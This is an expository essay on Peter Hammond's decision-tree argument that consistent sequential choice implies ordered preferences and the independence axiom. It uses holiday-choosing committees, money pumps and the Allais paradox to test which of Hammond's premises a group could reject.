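# Hammond's decision-tree argument for complete preferences, and the premises a committee can reject

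## Decision trees, preference orderings and agents with several members

Hammond's decision-tree argument is a theorem in decision theory about agents who face a sequence of choices. The economist Peter Hammond published it in 1988. He assumed that an agent has a policy for every finite sequence of choices and chance events, that its policy at each point depends only on what can still happen, and that nothing matters to it except which outcomes it can attain. He then proved that such an agent must choose as if it ranked all outcomes, and all lotteries over them, from best to worst, with ties allowed but every pair compared. Decision theorists usually assume such a ranking, whereas Hammond set out to derive it from the requirement that an agent's choices be consistent over time.

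The derivation matters most for agents with several members. A board, a family or a government may agree that one proposal beats another but have no common view on a third. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) asked why a society should have an ordering when it could use incomplete preferences, like those behind the Pareto rule, which ranks one option above another only when nobody loses by it. If his premises require only consistency over time, a group that leaves some disagreements open will eventually choose inconsistently, so it has to settle on a complete ranking, but if they require more, the group may be able to reject the extra requirements and keep its disagreements.

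### Decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of choice nodes, chance nodes and end points. The agent picks the next branch at a choice node, while a lottery with known probabilities determines it at a chance node. Each end point has a consequence, meaning whatever the agent may care about there. Writers disagree over how much a consequence may include. Hammond would include everything ethically relevant, though he admits that judging acts by their consequences has content only once someone has specified what the consequences are.

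A board with a post to fill can appoint candidate x today, or hold another round of interviews and then choose between y and z. A plan specifies what the board will do at each choice node it may reach. The available plans lead to x, y or z, and these results make up the feasible set of the tree. In a second version of the tree, waiting leads to a coin toss. On heads the board chooses between y and z, and on tails it must appoint x. A plan to wait then gives either an even chance of x or y, or an even chance of x or z. Hammond builds feasible sets from the end points backwards. At a choice node he pools the results available on all the branches, and at a chance node he mixes one result from each branch in proportion to the probabilities.

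A tree that put x, y and z before the board at a single meeting would have the same feasible set as the original two-round tree. Consequentialism, in Hammond's sense, requires the acceptable appointments to be the same in both trees. It differs from the moral doctrine of the same name. The philosopher Ned McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), quotes Hammond's formula that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

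### Choice functions and orderings

A choice function C specifies which options an agent finds acceptable. For each set F of available options, C(F) is the set of acceptable ones, and it always has at least one member. For example, if a host can serve tea, coffee or water and finds only tea and coffee acceptable, then C({tea, coffee, water}) = {tea, coffee}. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, supports the requirement that C(F) never be empty by quoting Kenneth Arrow: "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." If an agent can abstain, abstaining is one of the options in F.

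Hammond derives an agent's preferences from its choices between pairs of options. An agent weakly prefers y to z if y belongs to C({y, z}). It strictly prefers y if y is the only acceptable member of the pair, and it is indifferent if both are acceptable. A weak preference relation is an ordering when it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who weakly prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to water, also weakly prefers tea to water. An agent acts on an ordering if it accepts, from every menu, exactly the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu. Hammond and Zank, in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, call this ordinality and describe it as the standard hypothesis of rationality for choices whose results are certain.

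Completeness follows easily from these definitions because the agent has to accept something from every pair, so every pair counts as a preference or a tie. An agent that cannot compare two options but would take either of them therefore counts as indifferent. Testing whether the agent can be exploited would not distinguish indifference from a failure to compare either. Johan Gustafsson observes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if we relabel every tie in an ideally rational agent's preferences as a failure to compare, the new preferences are no easier to exploit than the old. The distinction makes a practical difference only when there is a third option.

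### The unanimity committee

Consider a committee of two members that prefers one option to another if both members do, and otherwise has no preference. It has three options, each with a pair of utilities, the first member's and then the second's:

- A = (1, 0)
- A+ = (2, 1)
- B = (0, 2)

A could be a seaside holiday, A+ the same holiday in a better hotel, and B a week in the mountains. The first member gets 1 from A, 2 from A+ and 0 from B, while the second gets 0 from A, 1 from A+ and 2 from B. Both like A+ more than A, so the committee prefers A+ to A. They disagree about whether B is better than either seaside holiday, so the committee leaves B unranked against both.

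If A and B were tied, any improvement to A would make it preferred to B. The better hotel in A+ is an improvement for both members, but the committee still does not prefer A+ to B. The committee therefore has a preference gap between A and B, meaning that it prefers neither, and at least some slight improvements or deteriorations to one of them would not change this. Gustafsson calls such an improvement a sweetening and such a deterioration a souring. A single person can also have a preference gap, for instance between an apple and an orange, if the person cannot compare their different qualities.

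Suppose the committee finds both options acceptable whenever it faces a gap in its preferences. Under Hammond's definitions, it is then indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, yet it strictly prefers A+ to A. No ordering allows this combination, because transitivity requires two options that tie with a third to tie with each other.

Some readers doubt that this implies anything about the committee's own deliberations. When a plain-language summary of Hammond's 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, a commenter objected that the result concerns only how an agent's behaviour can be represented, and that whether the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options is a separate question. The objection has some force, since Hammond's definitions start from what the agent accepts and leave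 out its reasons. But a committee still has to act, and if his premises are right, its actions cannot show the pattern just described.

### Independence and the product committee

When the tree has chance nodes, the agent needs preferences over lotteries as well as sure things. Independence requires that mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, not change the agent's preference between them. Formally, for any lotteries p, q and r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, the agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if it weakly prefers αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r. For example, someone who would rather visit Rome than Paris should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying home to a coin toss between Paris and staying home.

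Many people violate the independence axiom. The standard case is the Allais paradox, which Lotito sets out as two decisions in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most commonly, people take the certain million in the first decision and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. In both decisions, the choice matters only with probability 0.11, when it determines whether the person gets $1 million or a sub-lottery that pays $5 million ten times in eleven. With probability 0.89, the person gets the same prize whichever option they choose. That prize is $1 million in the first decision and nothing in the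 second, and independence implies that this difference should not affect the choice.

The product committee breaks independence for reasons of its own. It too has two members, with utilities of zero or more, and it ranks every lottery p by the product of their expected utilities:

V(p) = E_p[u₁] × E_p[u₂]

Here E_p[u₁] is the first member's average utility over the possible results of p, weighted by their probabilities, and E_p[u₂] is the same average for the second member. For a given sum of the two averages, their product is largest when they are equal, so the rule appeals to a group that cares about fairness. Since every lottery receives a single number, the product committee can compare any two lotteries and its ranking is transitive, so it has the ordering that the unanimity committee lacks.

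### Money pumps

The best-known argument against preferences that fail to form an ordering uses a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's example is a job candidate in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A corrupt dean charges $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 more to swap back to the full professorship. The candidate has then paid $60 to end up with the original offer.

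This scheme fails if the candidate knows that exactly three offers are coming. The candidate can then see that the second trade leads to the third, and so back to the full professorship less $60, and therefore accepts the first trade, refuses the second and remains an assistant professor. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a version that works on people with foresight. The dean first asks the candidate to pay a small fee for the full professorship already on offer. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post in exchange, and if the candidate refuses again, the assistant post. The candidate would accept the assistant post at the last step and, knowing this, would take the associate post at the step before. The opening choice is therefore between paying the fee and becoming an associate professor, and the candidate prefers to pay.

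Both schemes need a cycle of strict preferences, and the unanimity committee has none. It can still end up worse off. If it holds A+, it may swap A+ for B, since it prefers neither to the other, and then swap B for A, which both members like less than A+. But it doesn't have to make these swaps, and whether it does depends on how it treats its own past and future choices.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

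The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that each seem to serve one's concerns well but together serve them badly. In an example Hammond gave in 1976, a person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Refusing it leads to outcome c. Taking it leads to a second choice node, where the person can stop while the drug is still harmless (outcome a) or carry on into addiction (outcome b). At the start, the person prefers a to c and c to b. By the second node, addiction has set in, and the person prefers b to a.

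A naive chooser makes the best plan at every node without asking whether it will last, so they set out for a, re-plan at the second node and end at b, the worst outcome by the original ranking. A sophisticated chooser predicts the change in preference, rules out a because that plan will not last, compares b with c, and refuses the drug. A resolute chooser takes the drug intending to stop, then does stop despite now preferring to continue, and is the only one of the three to reach a. Lotito credits McClennen with the formal theory of resolute choice, though Hammond's example already allowed for it. Lotito, like much of the literature, uses "myopic" and "naive" for the same behaviour, while Gustafsson reserves "myopic" for an agent that treats each choice as if it were its last.

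The example also shows that "dynamic consistency" is ambiguous. In the usual sense, an agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it judged best at the start, which the naive drug user fails to do. Hammond uses the phrase to mean that the acceptable moves at a node must be the same whether the node is treated as part of the whole tree or as the start of a new, smaller tree. He calls this requirement almost tautological, on the ground that an agent who has reached a node faces only what lies beyond it. The naive drug user meets it, because they would also choose to carry on if the tree began at the second node, but the resolute one does not. Separability is a clearer name for Hammond's requirement, since it makes choice at a node depend only on what can still happen, and not on options passed up or events that did not occur.

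### From changing tastes to predictable regret

Hammond came to the subject around 1970 through a 1956 paper by Robert Strotz on consumers who abandon their own plans. His supervisor, James Mirrlees, had introduced him to the money pump, but Hammond was dissatisfied with it. He told Mongin (2019), in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, that the argument typically neglects that an agent grows poorer with each payment and may become less willing to make the next. He looked for a better defence of transitivity. His 1976 paper on changing tastes extended Strotz's problem from consumption to choice in general, and a 1977 paper used decision trees to justify transitive preferences. Neither paper dealt with risk. In 1980 he realised that the same idea would yield independence once the trees had chance nodes. The 1988 theorem combined the two results under the name of consequentialism.

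The 2022 restatement frames the argument in terms of regret instead of consequentialism. Hammond divides every menu into acceptable consequences and regrettable ones, where a regrettable consequence results from a mistake the agent could have foreseen, not from bad luck. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 adds a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, then reflects that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond calls preferences "prerational" if some pattern of behaviour, across all finite trees, avoids everything that those preferences would count as such a mistake, and he shows that prerational preferences must be complete, transitive and independent. He regards the paper as an advance on the 1988 one, though its proof adapts the earlier lemmas. His *Bounded Rationality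 with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers agents who can model only a truncated part of their tree and must assign a subjective value to the rest.

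## How the theorem turns consistent choice into a complete ordering

The part of Hammond's theorem that yields an ordering needs only decision trees with choice nodes and end points. Hammond discovered it while thinking about groups. Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice assumes "collective rationality", meaning that a society has an ordering of its options. Arrow defended this assumption with an informal version of path independence, the idea that a group's final choice should not depend on the order in which it considers its options. Hammond told Mongin that he realised in 1974 or 1975 that decision trees offered a different justification for the assumption.

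### The three axioms

Take a tree T and a choice node n in it. M(T, n) is the set of moves open to the agent at n, and M*(T, n) is the set of moves that are acceptable there. T(n) is the subtree that starts at n, which contains n and everything after it. In 1992 Hammond put three axioms on an agent's policy:

- Unrestricted domain: the agent has a policy for every finite tree whose end points carry consequences from a given set Y. At every choice node of every such tree, M*(T, n) is a non-empty subset of M(T, n).
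- Separability, which Hammond calls consistency: M*(T, n) = M*(T(n), n). The same moves are acceptable at n whether n lies inside a larger tree or starts a tree of its own.
- Consequentialism: there is a single choice function C such that, in every tree, acceptable moves lead to exactly the consequences in C(F), where F is the set of consequences attainable in that tree.

M*(T, n) is the set of moves that the agent's own standards permit, which may differ from what the agent actually does. The set may contain several moves, just as a consumer may be indifferent between several goods.

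Hammond told Mongin that consequentialism "does by far the most work". It allows an agent to treat a sequence of choices as one choice among complete plans, where a plan is acceptable if and only if its consequence is. John von Neumann made the corresponding claim about games in 1928, proposing that a game with many moves be analysed as if each player chose a whole strategy at once. Hammond thinks this holds only in a few special cases. One is a decision by a single person or by a team, which in game theory means a group with a common aim. A committee whose members have different aims is not such a team, so applying consequentialism to it treats it as a single decision-maker from the start.

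### Working backwards through a tree

To apply the axioms, we need to know which consequences the agent can attain from each node and which of them it can reach by acceptable moves. Call these sets F(T, n) and F*(T, n). At an end point with consequence y, both sets are {y}. At a choice node, we pool the results from the nodes that come next:

F(T, n) = the union of F(T, n′) over all n′ in M(T, n)

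F*(T, n) = the union of F*(T, n′) over only those n′ in M*(T, n)

In the earlier example, the board can appoint x today, or wait and then choose between y and z. If only y is acceptable in the second round, F* there is {y}, while F is {y, z}. If both appointing x and waiting are acceptable today, F* for the whole tree is {x, y}, while F is {x, y, z}. Hammond writes out the same recursion, with a further rule for chance nodes, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*. F* always has at least one member because the tree is finite and some move is acceptable at every choice node.

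By separability, the agent's acceptable moves from node n onwards are the same as if the tree had started at n, so the consequences it can acceptably reach from n are the same too. Consequentialism applies to the subtree starting at n as it does to any other tree, so F*(T, n) = C(F(T, n)) at every node n.

### The proof

Let F be a finite menu that contains x, y and at least one other option. Suppose a decision tree lets the agent either take one of the other options in F at the start, or move to a node m and choose between x and y there. The agent can reach every option in F from the start, so the acceptable consequences of the whole tree are C(F). From m, the agent can reach only x and y, so the acceptable consequences there are C({x, y}).

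The pairwise rule is that if x is in C(F), then x is in C({x, y}). The only route to x runs through m, so if x is acceptable overall, the move to m must be acceptable at the start, and x must be acceptable at m.

By the substitution rule, if x is in C(F) and y is in C({x, y}), then y is in C(F). The move to m is acceptable because x is acceptable overall, and y is acceptable at m because it is acceptable from the pair. A series of acceptable moves therefore leads to y, so y is among the acceptable consequences of the whole tree.

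If F contains nothing besides x and y, both rules hold trivially.

Let x R y mean that the agent weakly prefers x to y, which holds when x is in C({x, y}). To show that R is transitive, suppose that x R y and y R z. The set C({x, y, z}) has at least one member. If z is a member, the substitution rule makes y a member too, because y R z. If y is a member, the same rule makes x a member, because x R y. So x is a member in every case. By the pairwise rule, x is also in C({x, z}), which means that x R z.

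R also determines choice from larger menus. If x is in C(F), the pairwise rule gives x R y for every y in F. Conversely, suppose x R y for every y in F. Since C(F) is not empty, it contains some option w, and x R w, so the substitution rule puts x in C(F) too. The agent therefore accepts exactly those options that are at least as good, according to R, as everything else on the menu.

Conversely, any ordering can produce behaviour that satisfies the axioms. Let the agent accept every move that keeps at least one of the best attainable consequences within reach. Suppose that its acceptable moves at all later nodes lead to the best consequences attainable from those nodes. Any move it accepts now leads to a node from which the best attainable consequences are also the best attainable from the present node, so its acceptable moves now lead to the best consequences too. Working backwards extends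 this to the whole tree. The agent's behaviour also satisfies separability, because it depends only on what is still attainable. *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, by Hammond, therefore describes the ordering result as a complete characterisation of behaviour that meets the axioms. The axioms do not restrict which ordering the agent has, so a committee that copied one member's ranking in everything would satisfy them.

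Hammond also mentions an indirect proof through a theorem Arrow published in 1959. Instead of a pair, we put any smaller menu G in the subtree. The reasoning behind the two rules then shows that C(G) is the part of C(F) that lies in G, whenever that part is not empty. Arrow showed that a choice function with this property always picks the best options according to some ordering.

### The unanimity committee in three trees

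The unanimity committee accepts any option that no other available option beats. It therefore accepts both options when choosing between the basic seaside holiday (A) and the mountains (B), or between the better hotel (A+) and B. Between A and A+, it accepts only A+. From all three, it accepts A+ and B and rejects A.

In a tree with A+ on one branch and the subtree {A, B} on the other, the committee can book the better hotel (A+) today, or let it go and choose next week between the basic hotel (A) and the mountains (B). B is acceptable from the full menu, and the committee can get B only by letting the better hotel go, so letting it go must be acceptable. Next week, A is acceptable against B. By the substitution rule, A must then be acceptable from the full menu, which contradicts the committee's rejection of it.

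If the committee keeps its choices from pairs, no choice from the full menu will satisfy the axioms, including accepting only A+ or only B. The table lists the three trees that offer one option today and leave the other two for next week. In each tree the committee may accept today's option, waiting, or both, and each policy gives a different set of acceptable results.

| Option offered today | Choice next week | Acceptable next week | Possible sets of acceptable results |
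|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A or B | A and B | {A+}, {A, B} or {A, A+, B} |
| A | A+ or B | A+ and B | {A}, {A+, B} or {A, A+, B} |
| B | A or A+ | A+ | {B}, {A+} or {A+, B} |

All three trees have the same attainable consequences, so consequentialism requires the same set of acceptable results in each. {A, A+, B} is the only set possible in both the tree that offers A+ today and the tree that offers A today. It is impossible in the tree that offers B today, because the committee never picks A over A+ next week. The committee could meet the requirement in any two of the trees, but not in all three.

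The same difficulty arises for any agent that has a preference gap and finds both options acceptable. If R is transitive and the agent strictly prefers x to z, then for any third option y it must strictly prefer x to y, or y to z, or both. Otherwise z R y and y R x, and hence z R x, which contradicts the strict preference for x over z. The committee strictly prefers A+ to A. To satisfy the axioms, it must therefore rank A+ above B, which overrules the second member, or rank B above A, which overrules the first. A committee that added up its members' utilities would do both, since the totals are 3 for A+, 2 for B and 1 for A.

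### Which axiom the committee can drop

A committee that wants to keep its preference gaps can give up any one of the three axioms. Its resulting behavior is easiest to see in the tree that offers A+ today and leaves A and B for next week.

Suppose the committee gives up consequentialism. It might accept both moves today and both options next week, in which case A, A+ and B are all acceptable results. If it chose among all three at a single meeting, only A+ and B would be acceptable. The order of decisions then affects which results are acceptable, and the members may end up in the basic hotel (A) although both preferred the better one (A+). A more cautious committee might foresee this and insist on booking A+ today. It would never end up with A, but B would no longer be acceptable either, so the acceptable results would still depend on the shape of the tree.

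If the committee gives up separability, it can remember next week that it let A+ go, and for that reason accept only B. If the tree had started next week, with no earlier chance to choose A+, both A and B would have been acceptable. In the original tree, the acceptable results are A+ and B, just as at a single meeting, so the committee still satisfies consequentialism applied to whole trees.

Whether this counts as giving up one axiom or two depends on how we state consequentialism. In his interview with Mongin, Hammond applied it at every choice node of every tree. This version directly rules out the committee's reliance on memory, because the acceptable set next week is {B}, while C({A, B}) is {A, B}. The proof then doesn't need separability as a separate axiom, because it uses separability only to move from the whole tree to the subtree. Hammond and Zank derive dynamic consistency, separability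 and reduction from a single consequentialist hypothesis that covers both whole trees and subtrees, so a critic of that hypothesis has to say which of these principles is wrong.

Hammond thinks the memory should make no difference. He wrote in 1992 that once an agent has reached a node, an earlier recommendation about what to do there "carries no force", unless the agent regards its past resolution as ethically relevant, in which case the resolution belongs in the description of the consequences. He also challenged McClennen and the economist Mark Machina, who keep the ordering but reject independence by treating a subtree differently from a tree that starts at the same point. Hammond asked why subtrees should differ from such trees when there is risk but not when there is none. If they also differed without risk, the argument for an ordering would fail too, yet both critics readily assume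 one. This challenge has little force against the unanimity committee, which does not assume an ordering and can treat subtrees the same way with and without risk.

The committee might instead reject the unrestricted domain by declaring that nothing in {A, B} is acceptable. But if deadlock means the members stay at home, then staying at home is a third option on the menu. If both members like it less than either holiday, the committee will reject it unanimously and again face A and B. The alternative is to have no policy for some trees, which works only if the committee can keep those trees from arising.

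### What "complete" means in the theorem

None of these ways of avoiding the theorem's conclusion involves rejecting completeness, because completeness is not one of the axioms. Hammond notes in his 2022 paper that it follows immediately from the definition of weak preference, so R is complete before we consider any decision trees.

The argument needs the trees only for transitivity, which the committee already satisfies in part. Its strict preferences are transitive, because if both members prefer x to y and y to z, they both prefer x to z. The committee also satisfies the pairwise rule, because an option that nothing on the full menu beats cannot lose to any single option from that menu. It violates only the substitution rule, since it may choose either A or B when they are the only options, but when A+ is also on the menu it may choose B and not A, because A+ beats A but not B.

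The committee might therefore prefer to read x R y as "x is not worse than y", and to keep "tied" for options that its members find equally good. This would describe its opinions better, but it would not help it satisfy the axioms. The theorem rules out a pattern of acceptance, which stays the same whatever the committee calls its attitude to B.

### The prerationality theorem of 2022

In his 2022 paper, Hammond starts from an agent's preferences between pairs and asks whether any behaviour could fit them. He calls preferences prerational if there is a choice function that agrees with them on every pair, and a policy for all finite trees under which the acceptable moves at every node lead to exactly the consequences that the function selects from those attainable. His theorem shows that prerational preferences must be complete, transitive and independent, and must also satisfy a version of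 the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without known probabilities. He also proves the converse, that any preferences with all these properties are prerational.

The table of three trees covers every policy the unanimity committee could adopt for today's choice, so it shows that the committee's preferences are not prerational. Hammond says his theorem excludes preferences that leave some consequences incomparable, and refers to the philosopher Ruth Chang's 1997 collection on incomparability. He is right about a committee that would accept either of two incomparable options, but transitivity, not completeness, excludes that committee's preferences, because completeness holds by definition.

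The regret terminology in the 2022 paper makes no mathematical difference, since the regrettable consequences on a menu are those outside C(F). Hammond changes the treatment of separability more, by letting the agent form a new plan at each node and defining its actual behaviour there as the first move of that plan. He considers it irrelevant that the agent's plans may change along the way, because its behaviour is consistent "by construction".

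This construction gives the agent one set of plans for each subtree, regardless of what came before it. A committee that rejects A next week because it turned down A+ today needs two sets of plans for the same subtree, one for when A+ was available earlier and one for when it was not. The 2022 framework excludes this way of choosing by definition, so the theorem provides no separate argument against it.

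### Acting on an ordering and comparing options

A commenter on a summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* objected that the theorem is about how an agent acts and does not settle how it should compare its options. One reply is that Hammond's axioms are about norms. In 1992 he described an agent's policy as a rule specifying which decisions are ethically appropriate at each node of the decision tree. The theorem therefore limits what a committee can consistently judge permissible, as well as giving observers a convenient way to describe what it does.

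Hammond also replied to critics who found it crude to reduce ethics to maximising an ordering. He pointed out that an ordering can range over immensely complicated consequences, and compared it with an optimal strategy in chess. Ernst Zermelo's theory of 1913 shows that each player has such a strategy, but chess is so complicated that Hammond thought it inconceivable that anyone could find it. An ordering might likewise exist without giving anyone a practical way to compare options.

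This second reply concedes a good deal to the commenter. If nobody has to consult the ordering, a committee can satisfy the axioms while its members go on disagreeing. It could draw up a list by putting at the top any option that no other option unanimously beats, removing that option, and repeating the step with those that remain. Three lists are possible for the holiday:

- B, A+, A
- A+, B, A
- A+, A, B

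If the committee always picks the highest available option on its list, it acts on an ordering, respects every unanimous preference and satisfies all three axioms in trees without chance nodes. With the list A+, B, A, it always takes B over A. An observer using Hammond's definitions would conclude that the committee prefers B to A, although its members have never agreed that B is better.

The theorem requires the committee not to combine three choices: accepting both A and B, accepting both A+ and B, and rejecting A next to A+. The committee can meet this requirement without forming a view about A and B. Following the list does so, but it disadvantages the first member, who prefers the seaside and always gets the mountains only because of the list's order. If the committee let whoever speaks first decide between A and B, both would be acceptable again and the contradiction would return.

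Hammond set a modest aim for the argument in his paper on normal form games. He wrote that his results "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", by which he meant maximising expected utility with probabilities for every uncertain event. He thought they showed that defenders and critics of rival theories should both go beyond single choices and explain how to decide in trees. The unanimity committee has a rule for choosing from a menu, but that rule alone does not determine how it should choose between A and B after passing up A+.

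### Trees the committee may never face

A different objection to the unrestricted domain is that it requires too much. A couple planning a holiday will never encounter most finite decision trees, and it is not obvious why they need a policy for those trees. Hammond answered in 1992 that a theory with a narrower scope could not handle some problems that might arise, and that a complete ethical theory should cover even purely hypothetical ones. He told Mongin that a theory that works only for some trees is like majority rule, which produces an ordering for some combinations of voters' preferences and a cycle for others.

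The answer is more convincing for a theory of ethics, which is supposed to be general, than for a committee, which may only want a procedure for the decisions it will have to make. But Hammond also told Mongin that the domain need only contain the trees used in the proof. For the unanimity committee, the three trees in the table and their subtrees are enough. They involve three options and two rounds of choice, so the committee cannot dismiss them as far-fetched.

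To escape by restricting the domain, the committee has to make sure that at least one of these trees never comes up, which it can do if it controls its own agenda. For example, a standing rule might require it to settle the destination before the hotel. It would then face only the tree that offers B today and leaves A and A+ for next week. In that tree, it can accept both A+ and B without contradiction.

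Other people often influence the agenda, however. If the better hotel will hold a room only until Friday, the committee has to choose between taking A+ now and deciding between A and B later, whatever its standing rule. It could still be consistent across this tree and the one its rule produces, but the only set of acceptable results the two trees share in the table is {A+}. The committee would have to rule out the mountains altogether, although one member likes them best.

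Real decisions also tend to be too large for anyone to draw the whole tree. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, gives the example of an agency considering whether to deepen a village well. The agency starts with the costs of drilling and a stronger pump, and the effects of more water on local prices. It may then notice that a deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages, and so have to consider whether to commission a groundwater survey. Hammond proposes that such an agent analyse a cut-down tree, make its first decision, discard the branches that are no longer open, add detail to what remains, and decide again.

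The unanimity committee cannot appeal to the size of real trees, because its problem already arises in trees with only two rounds. Hammond's procedure does affect the use of separability. An agent that adds detail after each decision does not arrive at the subtree it had in mind at the start, so it can change its view of what is acceptable without being inconsistent. If the committee learns next week that the road to the mountains is closed, it may reasonably reject B. But it cannot give this explanation when the only change is that A+ is no longer available.

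Cutting the tree short also creates a difficulty for the committee. Hammond has the agent attach a single number to each branch where it stops the analysis, as chess programs do with unfinished positions. The unanimity committee has two numbers for each branch, one from each member. If the members disagree about which unfinished branch is better, the committee cannot rank the branches, just as it cannot rank A and B.

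## How chance nodes produce the independence axiom

The product committee has an ordering, so it can satisfy Hammond's three axioms in every tree that contains only choice nodes and end points. When trees also contain chance nodes, the same axioms require the ordering to satisfy independence as well, which can be proved with one small tree.

### A chance node followed by a choice

Let p and q be two different lotteries, r a third lottery, and α a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The tree T begins at a chance node n₀. With probability α, the agent arrives at a choice node m and picks either p or q. With probability 1 − α, it gets r without making a choice. If the agent plans to pick p at m, its overall prospect is the lottery p′ = αp + (1 − α)r. If it plans to pick q, its overall prospect is q′ = αq + (1 − α)r.

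As before, F is the set of results the agent can attain from a node, and F* is the set it can reach by acceptable moves. At a chance node, Hammond forms both sets by mixing one result from each branch according to the probabilities. Independence then follows in five steps:

1. The agent can attain p or q from m, and p′ or q′ from n₀. So F(T, m) = {p, q} and F(T, n₀) = {p′, q′}.
2. F*(T, m) = C({p, q}). Separability lets us treat m as the start of its own tree, and consequentialism applies to that tree.
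3. F*(T, n₀) = C({p′, q′}), by consequentialism for the whole tree.
4. p′ is in F*(T, n₀) if and only if p is in F*(T, m). This is the rule for chance nodes. Since α is positive, p′ and q′ are different lotteries, and the agent can get p′ only by picking p.
5. Therefore p′ is in C({p′, q′}) if and only if p is in C({p, q}).

By the definition of weak preference, the agent weakly prefers p′ to q′ if and only if it weakly prefers p to q, which is the independence axiom. The proof needs the unrestricted domain to ensure that the agent has a policy for T. The proof does not use transitivity, so an agent can satisfy independence without having an ordering.

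Both decisions in the Allais paradox fit this tree, with α = 0.11, and differ only in r. An agent that satisfies the axioms must find the same moves acceptable at m in both, so it cannot insist on the safe option in one decision and the risky option in the other.

### Events without given probabilities

Elections and horse races have no agreed probabilities. Hammond represents them with event nodes, where the state of the world determines the next branch but the tree assigns no probabilities. An agent's preferences may depend on what it has learned, so Hammond gives the agent a separate preference relation R_E for each event E.

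Suppose that E consists of two events, E₁ and E₂, which cannot both occur. If E₁ occurs, the agent chooses between a and b, and if E₂ occurs, it gets c. Write ⟨a, c⟩ for the prospect of getting a in E₁ and c in E₂. The five steps work as before, except that we pair the results of the two branches instead of mixing them:

⟨a, c⟩ R_E ⟨b, c⟩ if and only if a R_E₁ b

This is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. For example, a family will go to the beach if tomorrow is dry, and must choose between the museum and the cinema in case it rains. The principle requires the family to prefer the plan with the museum if and only if it would prefer the museum on learning that it is raining, regardless of how good the beach would have been.

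The principle does not by itself give the agent probabilities. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond constructs an agent that satisfies it but has no consistent view about which of two states is likelier. Three prizes, a, b and c, from best to worst, score 2, 0 and −1 in state 1, and 1, 0 and −2 in state 2. The agent ranks prospects by adding the scores for the two states. If it can have a in one state and b in the other, it prefers to have a in state 1, as though state 1 were likelier. If it can have b in one state and c in the other, it prefers to have b in state 2, as though state 2 were likelier.

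In 2022 Hammond excluded such agents by assuming that a single ranking of lotteries applies in every state. The agent in the example ranks the three prizes the same way in both states but ranks lotteries over them differently. It prefers a coin toss between a and c to b in state 1, and b to the coin toss in state 2. With the single-ranking assumption and the continuity condition described below, Hammond derived a unique probability for each state.

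*Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) gives a shorter argument for the sure-thing principle that avoids most of Hammond's assumptions. Its example is an ice-cream vendor whose profits depend on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the weather first, the crowd first, or one node with four branches. Sarin and Wakker assume that the vendor's preferences are the same for all three trees. They also assume that the vendor analyses a tree by folding back, replacing each later gamble with the sure sum that the vendor finds equally good.

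If the weather comes first, folding back requires the vendor to evaluate the warm-weather profits separately from the cold-weather profits. If the crowd comes first, it requires the vendor to evaluate the big-crowd profits separately from the small-crowd profits. Neither requirement alone implies the sure-thing principle, but a theorem W. M. Gorman published in 1968 shows that together they do. This argument needs no probabilities, whereas Hammond assumes that the agent reduces a sequence of lotteries to a single one by multiplying their probabilities.

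Sarin and Wakker assume that preferences are complete and transitive, so their argument does not apply to the unanimity committee, which may be unable to name any sure sum exactly as good as a gamble. It does apply to a committee that has an ordering but violates independence. Such a committee must either stop folding back or let its decisions depend on the order in which an analyst happens to draw two events.

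### Branches with probability zero

The fourth step of the proof fails if α = 0, because p′ and q′ then both equal r. Hammond avoids the problem by removing branches with zero probability from every tree. In *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees* (2024), he repeats the reason he gave in 1988, which is that a single such branch would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries.

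To see why, suppose that the agent has no chance of reaching m. Then the agent gets r for certain, whether it plans to pick p or q at m. If a plan is acceptable whenever its overall consequence is, both plans are acceptable, and so are both moves at m. By separability, both moves would also be acceptable if the tree started at m, so the agent is indifferent between p and q. Since p and q could be any two lotteries, the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries, even between a week's holiday and a week in prison.

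This argument depends on judging complete plans by their consequences. A weaker form of consequentialism would restrict only the set of results that acceptable moves can produce. The agent in this tree gets r whatever it would do at m, so the weaker form would allow any preference between p and q.

Removing the branches does little harm when there is only one decision-maker, who will never reach them, but it causes more trouble in game theory. Whether a player should stick to an equilibrium strategy depends on how the others would respond to a deviation, even though deviations have probability zero in equilibrium. Hammond mentions two other solutions. One is to require separability only at nodes the agent has a positive probability of reaching. The other is to give the remote branches infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. Hammond develops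 the second in his paper on non-Archimedean probabilities, where outcomes on an infinitesimally likely branch matter only if the options are tied on everything more probable.

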